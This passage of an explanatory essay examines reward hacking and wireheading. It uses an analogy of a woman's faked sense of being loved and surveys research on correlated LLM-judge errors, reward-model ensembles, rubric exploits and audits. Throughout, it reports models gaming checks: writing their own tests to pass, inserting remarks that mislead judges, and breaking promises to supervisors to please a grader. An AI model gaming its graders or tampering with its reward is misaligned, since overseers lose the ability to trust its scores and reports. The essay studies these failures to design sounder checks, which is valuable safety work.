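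More accurate judges made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, which gives the three an effective size of 1.4 independent judges, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size to 3.8. The three leading models still had a slightly more accurate majority vote than that mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate.

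*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found the same clustering on three sets of questions about what a piece of text implies. All 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions respectively, whereas independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such question in each set. Some of the clustering may come from questions that are hard for everyone, or from doubtful human answers. Building judges differently doesn't reliably help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions made many of the same errors.

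A check must also be independent of the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. The overrating is often worst for models from the judge's own company. For the same reason, a close friend who shares the woman's illusions about her husband would give a poor second opinion.

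### Why searching finds the shared errors

These percentages describe fakes chosen at random, but an agent that repeats whatever raises its signal keeps trying. With one check that passes 10% of fakes, the agent has an even chance of getting a fake past it within 7 tries. A second, independent check raises that to 69 tries, but only to 13 if the two checks' errors correlate at 0.5.

The minimum rule also affects which fakes the agent learns to use. A fake that passes only one check produces almost no signal, so the agent drops it, while a fake that passes both produces the full signal, so the agent repeats it. The agent therefore stops exploiting errors unique to one check and increasingly exploits errors the checks share, even if shared errors were rare at first.

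Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this mathematically for a panel of *J* judges whose scores the designer averages. In their simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own. The variance of the average error is then

*v* = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement between judges depends only on *u*. If every judge overrates long answers, they will all agree about a long answer, and their agreement will look like confidence.

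No analysis of the judges' scores can reveal the error that all the judges share, because the scores would be identical if the true quality of some answers were higher by any amount and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab conclude that designers need an outside measure of quality or another assumption.

If an agent writes *K* answers and submits the one with the highest average score from a group of judges, that score will overstate the answer's quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance of the error in the average score. This assumes well-behaved errors and no constant bias. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared with the other judges. With one judge and 100 answers, the bound is 3.0. An unlimited number of judges would lower it to 2.1, but searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 would raise it back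 to 3.0.

### Groups of reward models

The first attempts to train language models with several checks did so by combining reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the data. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

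They tried the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one flawed model gives a bad answer 9 and the other four give it 1, while all five give an honest answer 2. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, but the lower minimum, 1 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean lowers the bad answer's score to about −2.5 and leaves the honest answer's at 2.

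When the policy submitted the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30%. The gain reached about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human graders. With these noisier labels, the true score eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the other two.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the groups of reward models. Taking the minimum score and penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, but ended it only when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final result.

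Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared groups of reward models that had separate initial training with groups that shared their initial training and differed only in the final stage. In a test on summaries, the policy's chosen output beat the original model's 90% of the time with separately trained members, 87.3% with members that shared their initial training, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other rules, though the differences were small. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later used the minimum in a design that needs fewer computing resources because one network has several scoring layers. Scoring layers that share a network seem likely to have more errors in common than separate networks do.

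Even the most varied groups failed where their members agreed. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the group, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for faithfulness to the source, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

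A penalty for disagreement can't prevent this, since the members didn't disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within a group tends to be a useful warning for borderline cases but not for inputs far from the members' training examples, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training moves the policy towards those inputs.

### Joining an exact check to a judge

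Checks that work in different ways should share fewer errors than five copies of one design. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward model that scores the whole solution with a program that checks a mathematical answer against the answer key. On problems with awkward answer formats, the best program accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones. With a lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of correct answers, but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

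The HERO method lets the reward model rank answers only within the group that the program has accepted or the group that it has rejected. If the permitted range is 0.05, for example, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer can't outscore an accepted one, whatever its style. The table compares HERO with simpler rewards for a small model trained on 2,000 easily checked problems.

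| Reward | Accuracy on easily checked tests (%) | Accuracy on a hard-to-check test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weightings | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum barely improved on the program alone. Part of HERO's lead came from an extra step that gives more weight to questions where the reward model's scores vary widely, but HERO still reached 60.8% and 69.4% without that step.

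The gate depends on the program's accuracy, though. When the model trained on problems that the program handles badly, HERO scored 59.0% on the same hard-to-check test, about the same as the reward model alone (59.2%), although it kept a lead on a second hard test. The design is also vulnerable when the program rejects every answer to a question, because the reward model alone then determines which of them training favours. When this reward model was used without a gate on hard-to-check problems, the policy's accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% to almost zero in 100 training steps while its reward kept rising.

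For questions with no answer key, developers often use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, this lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, much as the cuckoo's rapid call makes up for its single open mouth. The paper considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

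*AdvancedIF* (2025) gave a reward only if the answer met every criterion. The policy then began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. Requiring every criterion gave little protection because one judge marked them all, so the same remark could mislead it on each one. The researchers trained a better judge and added criteria about such remarks, which they report solved the problem in their experiments.

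*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from misleading the judge. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. A mark counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it. With a weak judge, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

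The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted just one. Using a better judge therefore reduces the number of shared errors but doesn't change their kinds.

The rubric can also be a source of shared error. Even with the strong judge, models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models that judged without it preferred the original policy's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content. Any number of independent judges would have missed this if they all used the same rubric.

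Developers also use vetoes in practice. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two of Xiaomi's language models, a grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an answer had exploited a flaw. The reported share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training, not counting any exploits the grader missed.

### Who settles a disagreement

The investigation rule needs a way to determine which reading is wrong, and always trusting the same one turns the combined signal back into a single signal. If the woman relies on her world model, she can explain away an absent smile just as she explained away the cool letters. Her signal then follows her belief whenever the two conflict, and rehearsal scores 8 again. If she relies on the cue, the recording scores 9 again.

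A third source could decide instead. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) has a language model look for a contradiction between two answers and write a search query to resolve it with outside text. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of computer-operating agents to choose between giving a verdict and inspecting the computer further. The judge's reward depends on whether its verdict matches a recorded test of the outcome and on whether it made an inspection, so it learns to stop once it has enough evidence. In both systems a model still has to interpret the evidence, but the agent being judged could change that evidence only by altering a web page or the state of a computer.

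A third source can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that if designers measure the judges' errors against one imperfect standard, random noise in that standard looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Using two standards with independent errors removes this problem. The standards should work in different ways; for example, one could be an exact test and the other a separate judge. The woman might ask both her sister and an old friend who has never met the sister.

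Disagreement between judges can also be a useful warning, though it isn't conclusive. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes the spread between several judges' scores part of the training reward. But Hossain and colleagues found that the measured correlation between judges can fall while the panel becomes less reliable, if a few judges share a weakness that the rest don't. They tested rules suited to different patterns of error, and no rule was best for every pattern. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule, which again means consulting something outside the panel.

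### Delay, audits and surprise

Delaying the signal can make faking take more effort. Suppose the minimum rule raises the signal only after the cue and the belief have both stayed high for three evenings. If she has to repeat both fakes each evening, they take 6 units of effort and score 9 − 6 = 3. The friendship still scores 5 if it needs no more tending in that time. But if one evening's rehearsal convinces her permanently, the fakes take only 4 units and score 5, the same as the friendship. Delay works for sugar because the gut eventually detects the molecule itself, but three evenings may bring no new evidence about love. Delay also makes learning harder, since the agent has to work out which of several days' actions raised the signal.

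A random audit can happen without a disagreement to trigger it. Suppose a blunt friend questions the woman in the evening with probability *a* and always finds out the truth, and that the signal then falls to zero if nobody loves her. Under the minimum rule, the joint deception scores 7 − 6*a*, which is lower than the friendship's score once *a* is above a third. If exposure lowers the signal to −10 instead, the deception scores 7 − 13*a*, and an audit on about one evening in six is enough.

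In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a model that solved programming problems. A test that used few resources gave 3.5 points for a pass and 0.5 for a well-formed failure, but the model could pass by writing its own test. A stronger test could detect this but required too many resources to run every time. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers were cheats.

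Randomly auditing a third of the passes didn't stop the model from cheating, even though a caught cheat scored −2.5. Late in training, 46% to 56% of answers were cheats. This is probably because a cheat scored about 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 1.5 points on average, while an honest failure scored 0.5, so the model still did better by cheating on problems it couldn't solve. By this simple calculation, random audits would have to cover more than half the passes to make cheating score worse than an honest failure.

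Li and colleagues brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps, in all three runs and with about half as many audits, by auditing the problems with the fewest passes first. They chose these problems because training gives rare successes more weight, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A cheat that is the only pass among 16 answers to a problem gets a weight of 3.75, while a cheat that is one of eight passes gets about 1. This targeting did no better than random auditing when the penalty only lowered a caught cheat's score to that of an honest failure. With that penalty, if every pass in a group is a caught cheat, all the group's answers score the same, and training has no difference in score to learn from.

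All this assumes a stronger test that is reliable and whose errors don't depend on the policy. Programmers often have one. The blunt friend in the example always finds out the truth, but a real friend may be mistaken, and the woman can choose friends who won't ask.

Checks that the agent can't predict may also help. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) lists randomly dropping some rubric items among the methods in use. An agent that can fake four items out of five passes 60% of the time if the signal requires two items drawn at random, and never passes if it requires all five. So random selection is weaker than checking everything, but it requires fewer checks.

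A stricter form keeps some checks out of training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots, proposes scoring each behaviour twice, once with the check used in training and once with a panel that never contributed to the reward. A robot that has really improved should do well on both. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a panel for language models. They also found a measure that takes fewer resources: how likely the policy is, without seeing the rubric, to write the kind of answer it writes when the rubric is in its instructions. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped rising at about the time real progress stopped.

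Hidden checks become less reliable with use. If developers keep the versions of a model that do well on a hidden panel and discard the rest, they select for whatever scores well on it, including what scores well only because of the panel's errors. The woman has a more basic difficulty because she can't hide a check from herself, though her sister can hide one from her by visiting unannounced on an evening when the recording is playing.

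## Whether any grounding avoids both failures

Combining a cue with a concept makes the woman's signal harder to fool, but a deception that raises both readings still succeeds. AI researchers have also tried to design agents that have no reason to fool their own signals. Each proposal rejects part of the original argument. Some change what the agent values or how it evaluates its plans, and others change how it forms beliefs. Another view is that trained agents don't usually pursue their value signals.

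### What different agents do with a delusion box

An agent that receives its reward through its observations will use the delusion box to fake those observations once it is confident enough that the box exists. Ring and Orseau also worked out what three other kinds of agent would do.

A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the box can produce the right observations in 4, faking is worth 2⁶ = 64 times as much. The agent will therefore use the box even if it thinks there is only a 2% chance that the box exists.

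A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making wrong predictions about the real world, so it sets the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops looking at anything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It looks for observations that it can't predict, because these rule out the most theories about its environment. It learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other agents are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". But a knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't help the woman, because it would place equal value on discovering that everyone loved her and discovering that nobody did.

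The reward-driven agent resembles a drug user, except that it can fake its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still reason and learn about the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also destroy such an agent's program, the agent will, under some simplifying conditions, act as if its only goal were to survive, because it can collect the maximum reward for as long as it exists. A deluded agent may therefore be competent at everything else. A woman with a perfect recording could keep her job and lock her doors at night, and nothing in her daily life would show her that something was wrong.

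### Valuing the state of the world

Hibbard proposed calculating value from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. In one of his examples, the environment contains a switch that is set to a random position every fourth step and doesn't change in between. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent's model predicts this lower score, so the agent leaves its observations alone. If it had earned points for matching what it observed, it could have faked a match every time and averaged 1.

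This removes the motive to fake inputs, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to look. Hibbard argues that such agents keep observing because they score higher when their estimates are accurate, and his example scores the agent on being right. But the woman wants to be loved, so accurate knowledge helps her only if she can act on it. Suppose exactly one of two friends would return her affection, and she has time for only one. Finding out which would raise her expected signal from 5 to 10. If she couldn't choose between them, finding out wouldn't change her expected signal, so she would have no reason to play the recording or to look more closely. Hibbard notes a similar exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

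The proposal also assumes the agent has the right concept. A designer can't refer directly to parts of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet, so the designer has to write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on something in the learned model to match it. If nothing does, the agent may fail or keep learning in case a match appears. Hibbard thinks people also learn a model first and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their concepts of their mothers. He accepts that these attachments may change as the model does, which is how an ontology shift can make the signal track the wrong thing. He gives two small examples as evidence but doesn't prove that a broad class of agents would avoid delusion.

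An agent that is still learning what to value can also fail by shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this from direct self-delusion, which it agrees an agent has no incentive to attempt if its utility depends only on the state of the world behind its observations. A woman who would never play the recording might still seek out advisers who tell her that love amounts to no more than a weekly text message.

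### Judging plans by present values

An agent might also change the rule that turns states of the world into reward, known as its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this with diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to change something only if it lies on a path from the agent's action to the score that the agent is trying to raise. An ordinary reward learner has this path:

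action now → later reward function → later score

It can therefore gain by making its later reward function more generous. The remedy is to score every imagined future with the reward function the agent has now. Let R(*S*ₜ; θₜ) be the reward for state *S*ₜ when the reward function has settings θₜ. The ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(*S*ₜ; θₜ) over future times *t*. The redesigned agent, planning at time *k*, maximises the sum of R(*S*ₜ; θₖ), which always uses the present settings. The path to its score is now:

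action now → later state of the world → score under the present function

A more generous function in the future would no longer raise the score. But changing the function would still change how the agent behaved later, which leaves a longer path:

action now → later function → later action → later state → score under the present function

An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to protect its present values. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because his world model predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he cares about now.

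An agent that protects its present values also protects any mistakes in them. In one version of the diamond-collecting world, the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, and a visit to the user corrects it. The agent can also change the reward settings for rocks and diamonds by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent makes both rewarding and collects everything. An agent that protects its present function avoids the user and collects rocks. A third design plans as if it would always act on its present function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds, as its designers intended.

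The woman faces a similar choice if she has learned to count jealousy as love. She would avoid a friend who might teach her the difference if she protected her present values. If she ignored how other people might change her values, she would be open to the friend's influence, but also to that of a jealous husband who told her that jealousy is love.

### Extending the rule to beliefs

The same rule can apply to beliefs. The woman had no reason to rehearse when she used her present estimate of 30% to judge an evening of rehearsal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent has no incentive to influence its future predictive model if it plans with its present model and ignores how a change would affect its later actions. An agent that considers its later actions may want to preserve its model, because a changed model might lead it to pursue something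 else.

This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Human beliefs often aren't private in this sense. If believing that she is loved makes the woman visibly relaxed, and people like being around someone relaxed, then even by her present values she has a reason to make herself believe it.

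The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to enter belief states that the function misreads. For example, the woman might accurately believe that her colleagues need her, but her readout might respond as if they loved her. She could then raise the signal by making herself indispensable at work, without faking an input or believing anything false.

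A more basic limitation is that the rule covers only deliberate plans. The woman may stumble on a comforting thought and return to it because it raises the signal, and judging plans by her present values won't prevent this unless the same rule also governs how she learns.

### Training the world model only to predict

Another way to protect beliefs is to keep reward out of the world model's learning. The model would adjust only when its predictions were wrong, and comforting errors would not be rewarded. This would stop wishes from directly affecting inference, as they do when the woman makes excuses for cool letters, but she would still choose which letters to open.

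Suppose 100 letters arrive, 30 warm and 70 cool. The woman opens only letters from people who have usually been kind, which gives her 24 warm ones and 8 cool ones. A model trained purely on prediction will correctly learn that 75% of the letters she opens are warm. She will be misled if she assumes the same is true of all her letters, and opening more letters chosen in the same way won't correct her.

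A sufficiently good model could account for her choosing which letters to open. But it learns about the unopened letters only if they affect something she might later see. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that training a model to predict observations gives it no incentive to represent a fact that no possible observation would reveal. A friend's reproach about an unanswered letter would give her model that incentive, as long as she didn't also avoid the friend.

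An agent can avoid evidence without reasoning badly. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that wants only to survive, in an environment that deletes its program for one step whenever it tries a certain action. Eventually the agent stops trying that action, so it won't find out if the environment becomes safe. Someone who was badly hurt by a rejection may avoid asking for affection for the same reason, and may go on believing that the answer would be no.

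A separate motive could direct the search for evidence. Hibbard suggests that an agent could alternate between learning about the world and pursuing what it values, perhaps switching when its predictions become inaccurate. During the learning periods, the woman would open the letters she was least able to predict, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. But if she was good enough at choosing letters that suited her wishes, her predictions about them would be accurate and the switch might not trigger. A fixed schedule would avoid this, although she would have to open unpleasant letters even when her model was right.

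Also, only the model should learn from prediction. If the agent chooses its actions to make its predictions come true, it becomes the prediction-seeking agent that blinds itself with the delusion box.

### Whether agents pursue the signal

All these designs are unnecessary if trained agents don't usually seek high readings. Some AI researchers argue that reward changes an agent but doesn't necessarily become its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at those moments, which mostly concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does and still not want to press it, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

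Selection for high reward during training doesn't refute this. Evolution selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. Reward also doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a woman whose signal rose at parties where her friends were present might come to value either her friends or parties.

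Critics reply that the argument applies better to simple learners than to agents that plan with a detailed model of the world, because a planner can represent reward and aim for it. Language models also learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. A leading defender of the argument has accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to become the main goal of a model trained in the usual way.

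Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, now have some evidence about this. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the task itself will behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on documents that made different claims about what the grader rewards.

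In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33% to 86%.

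These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. They don't show that a model would tamper with its reward function if it could, which the original argument was mainly about. The models chose among ordinary actions based on what they believed the grader wanted, and they may have cared about approval or doing well rather than the reward itself. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but that the same is true of several related goals.

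De Font Reaulx proposes separating two roles of reward. A reward signal has to be simple enough for evolution to build in, but people usually also expect it to be what the agent is trying to achieve. He treats the signal as evidence about a more basic kind of value, which the mind represents as its goal. A high reward signal from a recording would then be like a high reading from a thermometer in a cup of tea. The woman could discount it without rejecting the signal altogether, provided she reasoned honestly about when it was wrong, though her motives could still affect that reasoning.

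### The mathematician who refuses a pill

Most mathematicians would probably refuse a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. In an online discussion of reward and AI, a commenter asked how ordinary learning could produce this refusal, since people fool their own reward systems in other ways.

A researcher who thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner answered that no innate reward is attached to the Riemann hypothesis. Proving it would be rewarding because it would satisfy curiosity and bring admiration. He argued that the mathematician might well accept a pill that would lead her to solve some other important problem and be admired for it. She would refuse a pill that only gave her a false memory of the proof, because it would bring neither a solution nor admiration. She would also refuse one that gave her only the pleasant feeling,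 just as she would refuse cocaine.

Some mathematicians would take credit for a correct proof that someone secretly gave them. Others would refuse, even though people would really admire them for it. The researcher's explanation is that social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking at the time, so admiration is less attractive to someone who knows she didn't earn it.

The commenter was not persuaded. He thought the refusal showed that people choose between futures by what will happen in them, even if they would feel the same in each. In his view, learning within one lifetime cannot teach an agent to care about anything except its own rewards, so a concern for the world must come from evolution, culture or imitation. He also thought caring about the right thing would be fragile. A dull agent might enjoy a video of its reward button being pressed, and a slightly cleverer one would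 care about the real button. An even cleverer agent would notice the wire behind the wall and want to short-circuit it.

The reply was that an agent that values the button won't want to cut the wire, because this would ruin the thing it values and change its values. Similarly, a person doesn't become addicted to a drug by understanding how it works, but she might by taking it, because the high reward would then change what she wants. No reward follows the video, so the agent learns that the video isn't the real thing.

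This answers the worry about clever plans better than the worry about the recording. A video of a button sends no current down the wire, but the woman's recording raises her signal, and she learns from that. Her present values may keep her from playing it the first time, but if someone else plays it for her, or she plays it once out of curiosity, her values can change as an addict's do. The mathematician also knows what the pill is, whereas a swindler doesn't offer the woman a choice between real and false affection, so her preference for real affection can't protect her from him.

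### Why a perfect grounding is impossible

No design can guarantee a correct reading, because a signal can depend only on something inside the agent. Let *x* be the internal state that the woman's signal depends on. Love normally produces *x* through faces, voices and years of shared experience, but *x* is a physical state that something else could also produce. In the 1950s, scientists found that rats with electrodes in their brains would press a bar for the current and neglect to eat. An electrode that set *x* directly would bypass every cue and every belief the woman has.

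None of the earlier proposals avoids this problem. An agent that values the world according to its model has no motive to plug in such an electrode, but someone else could. Asking a trusted friend doesn't help either, because the friend's answer has to enter the woman's mind before it can affect her signal.

The argument is sound, but it proves very little. It applies equally to every belief about the world and to thermometers, which nobody considers useless just because a match can warm them. Knowing that a signal can misrepresent its object isn't enough to work out how often it does, how much effort it takes to cause the error or how long the error lasts, and those are what matter to the woman.

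In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy surveyed proposed solutions to wireheading and concluded that it remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity. This is weaker than a proof that no adequate solution exists, since it means only that nobody had found one he considered reliable.

### What an adequate grounding requires

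An imperfect grounding could still be adequate if deceiving the value signal were harder for the agent than achieving what the signal is meant to track, and if errors were corrected before they did much harm.

A fake has to take enough extra effort to offset its greater reliability. Tending the friendship takes only 3 units of effort, but it sometimes fails, so a perfect fake scores lower only if it takes more than 5 units. The signal could also count only evidence that someone has to give something up to produce. A friend who wants to talk about dinosaurs but lets the woman talk about trains all evening has given something up for her. A swindler can do this too, but he has to keep doing it. A chatbot gives nothing up, so its willingness to talk about trains should count for very little.

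The signal could also stay low until the evidence was clear. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a reward function can encourage an agent to produce informative evidence by giving reward only when the agent has clearly done its task. The woman would then have a reason to ask her friend for help instead of assuming he would give it. But she might feel unloved for years if her friends were loyal and nothing tested their loyalty.

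Correction has to keep up with error. Suppose the woman's wishes raise her belief that she is loved by 5 percentage points a week, and contact with other people removes a fraction *r* of the accumulated error each week. The error settles at 5/*r* points, where the two effects balance. If *r* is a quarter, the error settles at 20 points. Her belief is then 50% instead of 30%, an evening alone scores 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, and she goes to see her friend. If *r* is a tenth, the error settles at 50 points, an evening alone scores 7, and she stays at home. Her choice changes at an *r* of one-sixth.

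Her own choices also affect *r*. If she stays at home, she sees fewer people, so less of the error disappears and staying at home becomes even more attractive. A source of correction that depends on her going out may therefore fail when she needs it most. Thirst doesn't have this problem, because an animal can't stop its blood from reaching the brain. Her sister's visits are more like thirst in this respect than anything the woman arranges.

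An adequate grounding can also become inadequate without any change in the agent's values. If a convincing fake takes 20 units of effort today and the amount halves every year, the fake will take as much effort as the friendship in two years, and less after that. Cheaper technology or an increase in the agent's own abilities could cause this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that isolating or encrypting the reward process is unlikely to work against ever more capable agents, and recommends removing the motive to tamper instead. An agent without that motive won't make the fake, however little effort it takes, but other people might, and it would become easier for them too.
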